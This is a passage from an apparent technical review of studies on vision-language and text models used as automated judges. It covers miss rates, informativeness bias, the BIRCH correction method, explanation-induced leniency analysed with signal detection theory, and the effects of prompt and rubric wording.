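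When the judges gave a single score, they changed it for 50 to 57 percent of the harmless changes and 56 to 68 percent of the real errors. The gap was 11 percentage points for Gemini, 9 for Qwen, 4 for GPT-5.4 and less than 2 for Claude. When the judges scored several criteria, they missed fewer errors, but the gap didn't widen for Gemini, GPT-5.4 or Qwen, and barely widened for Claude. Much of the apparent improvement could come from having more scores, any of which might change.

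These gaps probably understate how well the judges distinguish real errors from harmless edits. The measure counts any change in a score, up or down, and real errors may lower scores more consistently than harmless edits do. Some of the harmless edits may also be slight flaws that the reviewers accepted. Even so, a miss rate without a matching false-alarm rate is a poor measure of a judge's quality, for the same reason that J depends on both s and t.

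Gemini's good results when choosing between two answers also call for some caution, because Gemini generated the original answers. It might choose them because they are correct or because they match what it would generate. Gemini also generated the errors, which might make them easier or harder for it to detect.

Khan and colleagues also used another model to search the Gemini judge's written reasons for mentions of errors that its scores didn't reflect. It found only a few, mostly when the judge scored one answer at a time. Most of the errors the scores missed were absent from the reasons too. More reasoning helped the judge when it scored single answers with criteria and a rubric, but generally made it worse at comparing two answers.

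When the judges scored single answers, they had the most trouble catching errors of visual grounding and semantic interpretation. Visual grounding covers which objects are present, what they look like and where they are, which is what feature labels usually describe. Errors in this group resemble a describer's mistakes, such as naming the wrong object, inventing one or using too general a word. Semantic interpretation covers mood, cultural details and contradictions. The judges missed far fewer errors in both groups when they compared two answers.

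These miss rates can't be substituted directly for 1 − s in the formula, because grading a long answer is a different task from deciding whether one image shows one concept. They do suggest that a judge's accuracy depends on what it has to check. One altered answer describes pink cupcakes with chocolate sprinkles instead of rainbow ones. Both versions read equally well, so the judge can find the error only by looking closely at the photograph.

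## Judges that trust the text over the image

To measure how much judges rely on the image, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, tested them with and without it. Each judge chose the better of two answers to a question about an image, and its accuracy was the share of pairs on which it agreed with human annotators. The researchers define image reliance as

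image reliance = accuracy with the image − accuracy without it

On the pair comparisons from *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, none of six judges gained as much as 3 points from seeing the image, and two scored slightly higher without it. GPT-4o scored 66.5 percent with the image and 65.5 percent without it. On VL-RewardBench, a set of 1,247 pairs that several smaller models got wrong, the gains from seeing the image were all under 5 points.

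These gains may be small because the text of the two answers is already enough to predict which one people preferred, so small gains don't prove that the judges ignored the image.

### A preference for the fuller answer

Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o pick the more informative answer in each pair without seeing the image. They counted an answer as more informative if it went further beyond a minimal reply by adding explanations, facts or context. GPT-4o's choices matched people's for 91 percent of pairs in one sample of 100 and 94 percent in another, so the text alone was usually enough to make this judgment.

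In the *MLLM-as-a-Judge* pairs, annotators preferred the fuller answer about 68 percent of the time. Always picking the fuller answer would therefore score about 68 percent without using the image, slightly higher than any of the eight judges in the study's main comparison.

Informativeness bias is a judge's accuracy on pairs where people preferred the more informative answer minus its accuracy on pairs where they preferred the less informative one. GPT-4o scored 85.3 percent on the first group and 26.3 percent on the second, a bias of 59 points. It usually picked the more informative answer even when people preferred the other one. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a bias of 40.6 points.

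Overall accuracy then depends on how often the fuller answer is wrong. For GPT-4o on the original benchmark it is

0.68 × 85.3 + 0.32 × 26.3 ≈ 66 percent

With equal numbers of each kind of pair, it would be about 56 percent. When the researchers discarded pairs to even out the numbers, the judges' accuracy fell to around 55 percent, only slightly better than guessing.

In one example, the judge compared two answers to a question about the name of a park in a photograph. One answer stated that the name wasn't visible, which was correct, and the other gave a name and claimed that it was inscribed on a bench. The judge chose the invented name, although the same model, when asked the question directly, correctly replied that the image didn't show the name. The study gives examples of this problem but doesn't count how often it happens.

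Fuller answers also tend to be longer, and judges are known to favour length. To control for length, the researchers had GPT-4o pad the shorter answer without adding information and kept only pairs whose lengths then differed by at most five words. GPT-4o's informativeness bias fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points, so length explains only part of the bias.

The judge's instructions may explain some of the rest. They list accuracy, helpfulness, relevance, depth and level of detail as criteria, and only accuracy has to be checked against the image. Human raters used the same criteria, though, and evidently gave accuracy more weight.

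Wrong labels could also make the bias look larger than it is. Suppose people truly prefer the fuller answer in 75 percent of pairs, and 10 percent of the labels are wrong at random. Then a quarter of the pairs labelled as favouring the sparer answer would be mislabelled. A perfect judge would score 75 percent on those pairs and 96 percent on the pairs labelled as favouring the fuller answer, an apparent bias of 21 points. Zou and colleagues found many labelling errors in both benchmarks and corrected them by hand. Some errors probably remain, but they are unlikely to account for a gap of 59 points.

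### Correcting the answers before comparing them

Their remedy, called BIRCH, makes the judge use the image before it chooses:

1. The judge checks each answer against the image and corrects or removes whatever the image doesn't support. In one example, "Boeing 747" becomes "a commercial airliner", with a note that the exact model is impossible to confirm.
2. It merges the corrected answers into one reference text.
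3. It compares the original answers with this reference and picks the better one.

The first two steps take a single extra model call, which roughly doubles the running time. A simpler method has the judge write its own answer and use that as the reference. These are GPT-4o's results on *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, in percent:

| Method | All pairs | People preferred the fuller answer | People preferred the sparer answer |
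|---|---|---|---|
| No reference | 66.5 | 85.3 | 26.3 |
| Judge's own answer as reference | 65.1 | 80.7 | 31.8 |
| Corrected answers as reference (BIRCH) | 75.8 | 90.1 | 45.3 |

The judge's own answer is often short and may omit correct details that a candidate answer includes. In one case, the judge rejected a candidate answer for giving a road sign's position, which was correct but missing from the judge's own answer. BIRCH avoids this problem because the reference covers everything that either candidate mentions.

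Across eight judges and both benchmarks, BIRCH raised accuracy by 2.6 to 9.8 points, with larger gains for models with better vision. But GPT-4o still chose wrongly in more than half of the pairs where people preferred the less detailed answer. The same model makes the corrections and judges the answers, so its misreadings can end up in the reference. In one case, the reference kept an incorrect figure of 5.2 million instead of 5,200 million. All the judges are older models, such as GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.2, and newer ones may behave differently.

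### Removing or swapping parts of the input

Some newer models appear in *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026), which tests 26 judges on 1,804 samples. A judge first gives a response a score from 1 to 10. It then scores the same response again after the researchers have removed or replaced part of the input. For changes that should lower the score, they measure how much of the possible drop occurs. If y is the original score and y′ the new one, this is

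(y − y′) / (y − 1)

with any rise counted as 0. A response that goes from 9 to 5 has lost half of what it could lose, so the value is 0.5. These are averages for all judges and for three strong models in their reasoning modes:

| Change | All judges | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | 0.29 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| No question | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.21 |
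| Black image and no question | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| Question from another sample | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Image from another sample | 0.52 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.30 |

The clearest evidence is in the last two rows, where the response is paired with an unrelated question or an unrelated image. A judge can spot the unrelated question from the text alone, and nearly every judge gave that response close to the lowest score. An unrelated image makes the response just as wrong, but the judge has to look at the image to notice. In that case, GPT-5.1 took off only 30 percent of the points it could have. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 did far better, so not all strong models have this weakness.

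Low values for missing inputs are harder to interpret. A judge can often guess a missing question from the response, and it may not be able to express "impossible to tell" well as a number from 1 to 10. Lee and colleagues therefore gave three judges the option to abstain. GPT-5 mini abstained on 17 percent of samples, Qwen3-VL-8B on 26 percent and LLaVA-Critic-7B on 7 percent. For the samples they still scored, the average drop after removing an input was smaller than before (0.15 instead of 0.22 for GPT-5 mini). The option caught some of the unanswerable cases, but the judges still gave high scores in many others.

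The benchmark also includes four changes that should not affect the score: a caption added to the question, an unrelated image added to a text-only task, visual changes that preserve the content, and words printed on the image. The averages for these changes ranged from 0.84 to 0.91, where 1 means no change in score. For a response that first got a 9, an average of 0.84 means a shift of about 1.3 points. Much of this could be ordinary variation, because the reported variance between repeated runs alone would make two scores of the same input differ by about one point.

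### When an answer comes with an explanation

A pipeline that grades explanations along with answers gives the judge even more text. Suppose a VLM describes a dog lying on a patterned carpet when the floor is bare, and adds that a repeating floral motif is visible under the dog's paws. The explanation adds no evidence, because the same model generated it to support the same mistake.

In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much an accompanying explanation changes a judge's verdict on an answer. Their benchmark, JUPE, has 250 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to provoke hallucinations. The main set has 180 questions, of which GPT-5.4 mini answered 84 correctly and 96 incorrectly. The other 70 are easy questions with deliberately wrong answers. Fourteen judges saw each image, question and answer,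 without a reference answer, and chose one of four verdicts from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". The two "incorrect" verdicts count as a rejection. Only the explanation given with each answer varied.

A plain justification is 80 to 100 words that GPT-5.4 mini wrote when told to explain why the given answer was the answer. A chain of thought is the reasoning it produced while answering. Two controls use text that doesn't support the answer. One is a fixed passage of empty phrases about key visual elements and careful examination. The other is a chain of thought for a different question from the same domain. These are averages over the 14 judges on the main set:

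| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected (%) | Correct answers rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 23.3 |
| Plain justification | 29.7 | 12.6 |
| Chain of thought | 28.6 | 11.7 |
| Empty phrases | 45.5 | 25.1 |
| Explanation for another question | 74.5 | 54.0 |

Plain justifications cut the rejection of wrong answers by 12.7 points. Deliberately persuasive arguments did no more, with a cut of 12.5 points.

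Overall accuracy hardly shows the problem. With plain justifications, the average judge accepted about 12 more of the 96 wrong answers and about 9 more of the 84 correct ones. These changes nearly cancelled out, so accuracy fell by less than 2 points from 58.3 percent. If 90 percent of the answers were correct, accuracy would rise from 73 to 82 percent at the same rejection rates, even though the judges would catch fewer errors.

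The effect on a published score can be large. If a VLM answers half of its questions correctly, judges with these average rates would accept 67 percent of its answers without explanations and 79 percent with them. Adding explanations would raise the VLM's score by 12 points without changing any of its answers.

After a plausible explanation was added, judges accepted 36 to 39 percent of the wrong answers they themselves had called "definitely incorrect". With empty phrases instead, they accepted 10 percent, which is a rough estimate of how many verdicts change for other reasons.

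These rates come from a hard test, in which the wrong answers were natural mistakes by a capable model and the judges ran at their lowest reasoning settings. On a separate set of 120 questions about objects in everyday photographs, 12 judges rejected 73.0 percent of wrong answers when shown no explanation and 57.5 percent when shown a plain justification. The judges did much better on these questions than on the hard test, but explanations misled them about as much.

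### Discriminability and the decision criterion

The explanations could have made the judges worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, or more willing to accept any answer. Cai and colleagues distinguish these effects using signal detection theory, which assumes that a judge forms an impression of how well each answer fits and accepts the answer if that impression is strong enough. Correct answers make a stronger impression on average, but some incorrect answers make a stronger impression than some correct ones.

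Discriminability, d′, is the distance between the average impressions of correct and wrong answers, in standard deviations. The decision criterion, c, is the strength of impression that the judge requires, measured from the midpoint between those averages. A c of 0 is neutral, and a negative c means that the judge leans towards accepting. Let W be the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects and R the share of correct answers that it rejects. Then

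d′ = z(W) − z(R)

c = ½ × [z(W) + z(R)]

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.16) is about −1.

Gemma 3-12B, an open model from Google, rejected 46.9 percent of wrong answers and 28.6 percent of correct ones when there was no explanation:

d′ = −0.08 − (−0.57) = 0.49

c = ½ × (−0.08 − 0.57) ≈ −0.32

With plain justifications, it rejected 21.9 and 10.7 percent:

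d′ = −0.78 − (−1.24) ≈ 0.47

c = ½ × (−0.78 − 1.24) = −1.01

The judge's ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones barely changed, but its criterion moved 0.69 standard deviations towards accepting. As a result, it accepted more of the correct answers (higher sensitivity) and rejected fewer of the wrong ones (lower specificity).

If Gemma had only lost discriminability, with d′ falling to 0 and c staying at −0.32, it would have rejected 37 percent of both correct and wrong answers. It would have rejected more correct answers than before, but it actually rejected fewer. It would also have caught more wrong answers than it did with the plain justifications.

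The average over the 14 judges follows the same pattern. Plain justifications moved c by −0.39 and chains of thought moved it by −0.45, and both 95 percent confidence intervals exclude zero. The average changes in d′ were smaller, at +0.04 and +0.09. However, the interval for plain justifications runs from −0.16 to +0.26, which is wide given that d′ without explanations was about 0.5. The study shows a clear shift in criterion but can't rule out a moderate change in discriminability. The formulas also assume that impressions of correct and wrong answers vary equally, which can't be confirmed from one pair of rejection rates.

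### What the controls add

The empty phrases moved c slightly towards rejection, by 0.08. Extra text therefore makes judges lenient only if it supports the particular answer.

When answers came with explanations written for another question, all 14 judges moved towards rejection, by 0.95 on average. They rejected 54 percent of correct answers, although they were instructed to judge only whether the final answer was correct given the image. Judges therefore partly grade the explanation, so a bad explanation can lead them to reject a correct answer and a good one can lead them to accept a wrong answer.

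This is a good reason to keep a describer's rationale out of the judge's prompt, as Meissen and colleagues do in their detection test. A short label contains little that could persuade the judge. An answer with an explanation is more likely to mislead it, especially when both arrive as one text. Cai and colleagues converted the verdicts of six open models to a scale from 0 to 1. A plain justification raised the average rating of wrong answers by 0.14 when it was in a separate field and by 0.23 when it was part of the response.

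Marking the image can add to the effect. For the everyday photographs, the researchers drew a red box around the object that the answer named, even when the answer was wrong. Adding the box to the justification lowered the share of wrong answers rejected from 57.5 percent to 50.3 percent, although the box showed only where the object was and gave no evidence that the answer was right. Pipelines that give the judge heatmaps may have a similar problem, but this experiment didn't test them.

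### Two judges that resisted

Most judges became more lenient toward wrong answers when there was a plausible explanation. The open models changed most, with their rejection rate for wrong answers falling by about 20 points. The rate fell by 4 to 13 points for four of the six proprietary models and rose for the other two.

With plain justifications, Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected only six more of the 96 wrong answers, an increase from 61.5 to 67.7 percent. Its criterion moved slightly towards rejection, and by about the same amount with empty phrases, so the content of the explanations seems to have had little effect on its judgments. Its rejection rate for wrong answers also changed little on the everyday photographs, from 92.5 percent without an explanation to 90.8 percent with one.

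GPT-5.6 Luna went from 28.1 to 38.5 percent because its d′ rose by 0.50. Its initial d′ was only 0.17, close to guessing, and empty phrases also raised it by 0.29. On the everyday photographs, plain justifications lowered its rejection of wrong answers from 75.0 to 70.8 percent, so its resistance on the main set may not carry over to other images.

### Asking the judge to be careful

Cai and colleagues also tried adding one sentence to the judge's instructions. The two most effective versions told the judge to be conservative about accepting the answer, or to determine its own answer before checking the candidate. With chain-of-thought explanations, the averages for ten judges were:

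| Condition | Wrong answers rejected (%) | Correct answers rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 40.2 | 22.5 |
| Explanation | 24.1 | 9.8 |
| Explanation, "be conservative" | 30.8 | 13.7 |
| Explanation, "answer first" | 26.8 | 11.2 |

Neither instruction returned the average to its level without explanations. The d′ computed from these averages is about 0.6 in all three rows with an explanation, so the instructions made the judges somewhat stricter but no better at telling right from wrong.

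The effect of telling the judge to be conservative varied a lot between models. It raised Gemma 3-12B's rejection rate for wrong answers from 27.1 to 50.0 percent, above its rate without explanations, while InternVL3.5-8B's rate went from 12.5 to 11.5 percent. Gemma 3-4B became too conservative and rejected half of the correct answers. Anyone who adds this instruction needs to test it on the judge they plan to use, with both correct and wrong answers.

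The "answer first" prompt was also a weak test of the idea, because its next sentence told the judge to output only its verdict, leaving no space to write down its own answer. In a separate test, six open models reasoned step by step before giving a verdict. With this reasoning, explanations raised the ratings of wrong answers by 0.12 instead of 0.14. But the models also rated wrong answers higher when no explanation was given, so the final ratings were still higher than without the reasoning.

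### Evidence that judges still use the image

The judges weren't blind to the images. Cai and colleagues replaced each image with a blank one for 11 judges, with and without explanations. In 40 of 44 combinations of judge and condition, d′ was lower with the blank image. The average rejection rates, in percent, were:

| Condition | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
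| No explanation, real image | 42.6 | 25.9 | 16.7 |
| No explanation, blank image | 59.9 | 54.3 | 5.6 |
| Plain justification, real image | 25.7 | 12.8 | 12.9 |
| Plain justification, blank image | 37.1 | 29.6 | 7.5 |

The real image increases the difference in both conditions, so an explanation doesn't fully replace the visual evidence. The last row is still worrying because the judges accepted 63 percent of wrong answers and 70 percent of correct ones when they had a plain justification and no visual evidence.

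These rates also give a figure comparable to image reliance. Balanced accuracy is half the sum of 100 and the difference in the last column, so the real image added about 5.5 points without an explanation and 2.7 points with one. A judge can use the image and still gain only a few points from it. These gains are close to those Zou and colleagues found on a different task.

### Scoring the explanation itself

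Another approach is to check the explanation's claims separately, so that the argument as a whole can't influence the check. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) proposes two scores for this, meant for people who can't see the image, such as blind users.

Visual Fidelity measures whether the explanation describes the image correctly. A language model turns the explanation into yes-or-no questions about visual details. For the dog on the carpet, one might be "Does the floor show a repeating floral motif?" A VLM answers each question from the image, without seeing the explanation or the answer it supports. The score is

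Visual Fidelity = number of "yes" answers / number of questions

An explanation can score 1 here and still be useless. "The dog is indoors and lying on the floor" may be entirely true, but it fits bare boards as well as carpet. The second score, Contrastiveness, measures whether the explanation favours the chosen answer over the alternatives. The method masks any mention of the possible answers in the explanation. A text model then estimates the probability P that the masked explanation implies each answer:

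Contrastiveness = P(chosen answer) / sum of P over all possible answers

In the paper's example, a VLM must choose whether a photograph shows morning, noon, afternoon or dawn, and it wrongly chooses noon. Its explanation mentions a clock on a building but not the time on it, and claims that the shadows show the sun at its peak. The explanation implies noon with a probability of 0.98, afternoon with 0.72, morning with 0.01 and dawn with almost zero, so Contrastiveness is 0.98 / 1.71 ≈ 0.57. Visual Fidelity is 0.50 because the claim about the shadows is false. The product of the two scores is about 0.29, whereas three older text-based measures scored the same explanation between 0.88 and 1.00.

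Each score compensates for a weakness in the other. Contrastiveness never uses the image, so an explanation containing an invented decisive detail can score highly on it. Visual Fidelity should detect the invention, unless the checking model makes the same mistake. Since "yes" always counts in the explanation's favour, a checking model that outputs "yes" too readily will also inflate the Visual Fidelity score.

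He and colleagues tested the scores on explanations from three VLMs, using 500 questions from each of three datasets. A useful score should be higher when the VLM's answer is right, so the table shows the average score for right answers minus the average for wrong ones. Simulatability, an older measure, rates how well the explanation leads to the model's answer, and plausibility rates how well the explanation fits common sense.

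| Score | A-OKVQA (everyday images) | VizWiz (photographs by blind people) | MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual Fidelity | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Contrastiveness | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Product of the two | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Simulatability | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Plausibility | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.01 |

Plausibility hardly distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, which fits Cai and colleagues' findings on convincing explanations. The product works best on A-OKVQA. On the other two datasets, it works only slightly better than simulatability. VizWiz has no fixed list of possible answers, so a language model had to generate the alternatives for Contrastiveness. For GPT-4o's answers on that dataset, the product was higher when the answer was wrong than when it was right.

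The researchers also tested whether the scores help people decide if a VLM's answer is correct when they cannot see the image. Showing participants the product of the two scores alongside the explanation raised their accuracy by 11.1 percentage points and reduced the rate at which they believed wrong answers by 15.4 points. Describing the scores in words instead of numbers improved their decisions further. The main tests used three older VLMs, LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and GPT-4o, and newer models may make errors that are harder for GPT-4o, the checking model, to catch. All five remedies in the JUPE study were added instructions, so it remains untested whether checking claims one by one would stop a judge from becoming more lenient.

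## Wording of the judge's prompt and the scoring rubric

Telling a judge to be conservative changes one line of its prompt, and other parts of the prompt can move its verdicts too. Suppose a VLM answers that a dog is lying on a patterned carpet and explains why, and a judge grades the explanation. Each of these parts can affect the grade:

| Part of the prompt | Example | How it can change the verdict |
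|---|---|---|
| Question | "Is the explanation true?" or "Is it complete?" | The judge grades a different property. |
| Evidence | The photograph, a correct answer, or only the text | The judge can't detect an error without the evidence that reveals it. |
| Criteria and weights | Accuracy counts twice as much as detail | The same flaw costs more or less, which can change which of two explanations wins. |
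| Scale and anchors | Grades 1 to 5, with an example of each | The anchors set the boundaries between grades. More grades mean more boundaries to cross. |
| Order of options | Explanation A comes before explanation B | A judge that leans towards the first option favours A. |
| Rule for doubtful cases | "If unsure, answer no" | Borderline cases all move in the same direction. |
| Order of the output | Reasons first or grade first | Reasons written after the grade can't influence it. |

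The table gives mechanisms, not sizes. A judge that is never unsure, for example, will ignore a rule for doubtful cases.

### Grading an explanation without the image

*On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (Sammani, Chamiti and Deligiannis, 2026) studies VLMs that write out their reasoning before they answer. In one test, a judge receives the question and the VLM's reasoning but not the image or the correct answer. It grades from 0 to 10 how well someone could answer the question from the reasoning alone, and also predicts the answer.

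This grade doesn't measure whether a description is true. If the VLM writes in its reasoning that the floor under the dog is bare wooden boards, the text fully answers the question of what the dog is lying on. The reasoning therefore deserves a 10 under this rubric, even if the photograph shows a carpet.

The researchers compare the predicted answer with the correct one, which partly checks the reasoning. "Wooden boards" would count as wrong. But if the reasoning correctly identifies a carpet and invents a floral motif, the predicted answer will still be right, and the comparison will miss the invention.

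In a sample of 250 questions, the VLMs' answers were right 75.9 percent of the time and the judge's predictions were right 76.4 percent of the time. The judge and the VLMs agreed on 94.3 percent of questions. Since the VLMs were wrong on 24.1 percent and the judge differed from them on only 5.7 percent, the judge must have repeated at least three quarters of their wrong answers. A test of sufficiency should produce this result, because the reasoning did lead to the VLM's answer, but the high agreement is no evidence that the reasoning was true.

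The prompt also requires the judge to output the grade first, then the predicted answer, then a short explanation of the grade. Because language models generate text in order, the judge grades whether the question is answerable before it has tried to answer it, unless it reasons before starting this output. Putting the grade last would avoid this.

### A rule for doubtful cases

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to describe features inside Llama 3.1 8B, a text-only model. GPT-4.1 mini compared each description with an existing label for the same feature and graded it from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted the grades to a scale from 0 to 1. The judge's prompt includes the line "If unsure between 4 and 5, choose 5."

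The line makes sense because the prompt defines a 5 as the same meaning or a very similar one, and two good labels for a feature will rarely use the same words. But each doubtful case that would otherwise get a 4 gains 0.25. If 20 percent of descriptions are doubtful cases and half of those would otherwise get a 4, the rule adds 0.025 to the average, or 2.5 points out of 100.

A shift of that size wouldn't matter for the main comparison, in which the model trained to describe its own features scored 76.2 and a simple method that copies the label of the most similar known feature scored 58.5. It could matter for smaller gaps, such as the one between the trained model and a larger model from the same family, which scored 74.1, because the rule would help whichever model produced more near-matches.

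The anchors in this prompt also affect what counts as a near-match. "Mentions of jazz musicians and concerts" gets a 4 when the expected label is about music in general, and "Shakespeare's plays" gets a 5 when the expected label is about his works. Both descriptions are too narrow. In a detection test, a description that covers only jazz would miss every other kind of music, which would lower recall. No anchor shows a description that is too broad, such as "animals" for a feature that responds to pets, so how much such a description lowers the score depends on the judge model.

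The judge is supposed to decide whether the trained model's description fits when the feature activates, but it sees only that description and the feature's existing label, not the text that activates the feature. If the existing label is wrong, a correct description gets a low grade. For example, one feature responds to phrases such as "rather than", but its existing label was about computational terms. The trained model's description, about comparisons and contrasts, was better but got the lowest grade. Li and colleagues examined 100 descriptions with that grade and attributed about 44 percent to poor existing labels, 11 percent to the judge, and only about 27 percent to clear mistakes by the trained model. In the rest, the feature activated too rarely to describe well.

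This judge's measured agreement with a person also depended on the scoring rule. The person and the judge each compared the same 100 pairs of descriptions, and they made the same choice in 64. Giving partial credit for small differences raised the reported agreement to 81.25 percent.

### Scales that run in opposite directions

A rubric can also combine scales on which a high grade is good with one on which a low grade is good. Suppose a judge grades explanations from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and invented detail, where 5 on the last scale means a lot of invention:

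| Explanation | Accuracy | Completeness | Invented detail | Plain average | Average with the last scale reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3.33 | 4.67 |
| Second | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.67 | 3.00 |

A program that takes the plain average ranks the worse explanation first. Reversing the last scale before averaging fixes this, but the judge can still misread the scale. If it gives the first explanation a 5 for invented detail because 5 was good on the other scales, the corrected average falls from 4.67 to 3.33. A reader can't tell from the grades alone whether the judge found an invention or misread the scale. Renaming the scale "freedom from invented detail" is safer because 5 is then always good.

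A reversed question caused a similar error in an early version of *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), a benchmark of how much rewording an instruction changes a judge's answers. Most of its factuality instructions used "yes" for an accurate statement, but one asked whether the text contained errors, so "no" meant accurate. A judge that answered both kinds correctly appeared to contradict itself. The researchers recognised that the fault was in the instructions because the apparent error rate was nearly the same for every judge.

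### Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning

The researchers withdrew that version and rebuilt the benchmark, which concerns only text judges. The new version has 880 items from existing datasets with human labels, covering four tasks. Each task has five instructions intended to mean the same thing, and each item comes with two of them. One pair is "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." and "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO."

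A program checked that both instructions in a pair allow the same answers, run in the same direction, use the vocabulary of their own task and aren't near-duplicates. No independent person checked that they call for the same judgement, so some of the measured effect could come from differences in meaning.

A judge may change its answer even when the instruction stays the same. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore put each item to the judge four times, twice with each wording, and computed

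change in agreement = agreement between wordings − agreement between repeats

For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same coherence grade 99.8 percent of the time when the instruction was repeated, but only 79.2 percent of the time when it was reworded. The change is −0.206. These are the averages across judges:

| Task | Possible answers | Judges included | Change in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
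| Grade the coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | 19 | −0.181 |
| Decide whether a statement is true | Yes or no | 24 | −0.057 |
| Choose the better of two responses | A or B | 20 | −0.045 |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | A or B | 24 | −0.034 |

The study covered 25 judges from eight developers, none of them OpenAI. Models from the same developer tend to behave alike, so the researchers allowed for this when they tested the averages. Only the coherence and factuality effects were then reliably larger than 0.02, the smallest change they had set as important.

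Coherence was also where judges differed most. Llama 3.1 8B lost 0.332 and Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 0.062. Larger models weren't consistently more stable. Among three Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the largest was slightly the least stable on relevance.

Much of the coherence effect comes from the five-point scale. Merging grades 4 and 5 into "high" and the rest into "low" shrank the average change from −0.181 to −0.074. Most disagreements on the original scale were only one grade apart. But merging grades doesn't make the judge more certain, and a yes-or-no format can hide instability. A judge that assigns "yes" a probability of 95 percent under one wording and 55 percent under another will usually answer "yes" both times.

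A noisy judge can also look stable on this measure. Let p and q be the probabilities that the judge gives each possible answer to an item under the two wordings. The expected change in agreement for that item is

−½ × Σ (p − q)²

where the sum runs over the possible answers. Suppose one judge never varies between repeats, but rewording changes its answer on 20 percent of items. Each of those items contributes −1, so the average is −0.20. Another judge always answers "yes" under the first wording, and answers "yes" 80 percent of the time on every item under the second. Rewording again changes a fifth of the answers, but the average is only −0.04. For this reason, the averages leave out the 11 combinations of judge and task in which a judge agreed with itself less than 90 percent of the time.

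Format instructions also matter. On the relevance task, which uses medical passages about COVID-19, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave unusable output in 32.7 percent of calls with one wording of each pair and 12.2 percent with the other. Some wordings didn't limit the reply to a single letter. The model also refused about a quarter of the calls. A pipeline that counts such replies as "no" would record a negative verdict that the judge never gave.

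These results concern changes to individual verdicts. If as many verdicts rise as fall, the average over hundreds of explanations will hardly change, though their ranking might. The design also can't show which wording is best, because each pair of wordings had its own set of items.

### Making the instruction stricter

Changing how strict a judge should be is a different kind of edit, because it changes what the instruction means. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* with RuVerBench, a benchmark for text judges. Each of its 2,458 items has a model's output, one criterion and a human label for whether the output meets it. The outputs are research reports averaging about 7,100 tokens and records of coding sessions averaging about 49,400.

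The strongest judges were about as accurate as the human annotators. On the reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a balanced accuracy of 94.7 percent, and the annotators averaged 94.5 percent against the final labels. On the coding records, GPT-5.4 had 89.4 percent, and the annotators averaged 90.5 percent.

The researchers then added a few lines to the standard prompt for six judges. The strict version allowed a "yes" only when the output met the criterion explicitly and completely. The flexible version told the judge to accept different wording with the same meaning. These are the results on the coding records, with changes in percentage points:

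| Judge | Standard prompt (%), full benchmark | Flexible | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.3 | −2.5 | −9.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 81.3 | −8.1 | −1.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 80.8 | −4.1 | −4.6 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 78.7 | +1.8 | +2.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 77.1 | −5.6 | +8.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.0 | −5.2 | +11.8 |

Peng and colleagues conclude that weaker judges are more sensitive to the prompt, and suggest that smaller models are less able to handle changes in phrasing. The two weakest judges' results did change a lot, but Kimi K2.6, the strongest of the six, also lost 9.2 points. On the research reports, no change exceeded 4 points, and the two weakest judges weren't consistently more sensitive than the others.

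The signs in the strict column suggest another explanation. A strict instruction should help a judge that accepts too much and hurt one that is already balanced. Take two hypothetical judges with the same ability to tell right from wrong (d′ = 1.77), and suppose the strict instruction moves each one's decision criterion by 0.6 standard deviations:

| Judge | Sensitivity and specificity before | After | Change in balanced accuracy |
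|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.95 and 0.55 | 0.85 and 0.77 | +6 points |
| Balanced | 0.81 and 0.81 | 0.61 and 0.93 | −4 points |

The instruction has the same effect on both judges, and neither gets better at distinguishing correct outputs from incorrect ones. The weaker judges in the study may have been more lenient to begin with. Comparing sensitivity and specificity under each prompt would test this.

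The exact figures are also uncertain because the researchers ran these comparisons on a fifth of the benchmark, about 169 coding criteria, of which probably only about 30 were unmet. The score averages balanced accuracy over four categories, so if the unmet criteria are spread evenly across them, changing the verdict on one moves the overall score by about 1 to 4 points.

Judges also apply the same wording differently. On the coding records, GPT-5.4 tended to treat optional conditions as required, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps. On the research reports, GPT-5.4 was more permissive and Claude was strict. Claude rejected one report because it described the right safeguard without explicitly calling it necessary. A rubric tuned for one judge may therefore be too strict or too lenient for another.

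### Checking several criteria in one call

Putting several criteria into one call is cheaper, but the judge has to search the same material for evidence on all of them. On the research reports, this changed accuracy by between −6.5 and +2.3 points. The losses on the coding records were much larger:

| Criteria per call | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | −20.0 | −8.9 | −4.9 |
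| Three | −25.6 | −27.8 | −19.3 |
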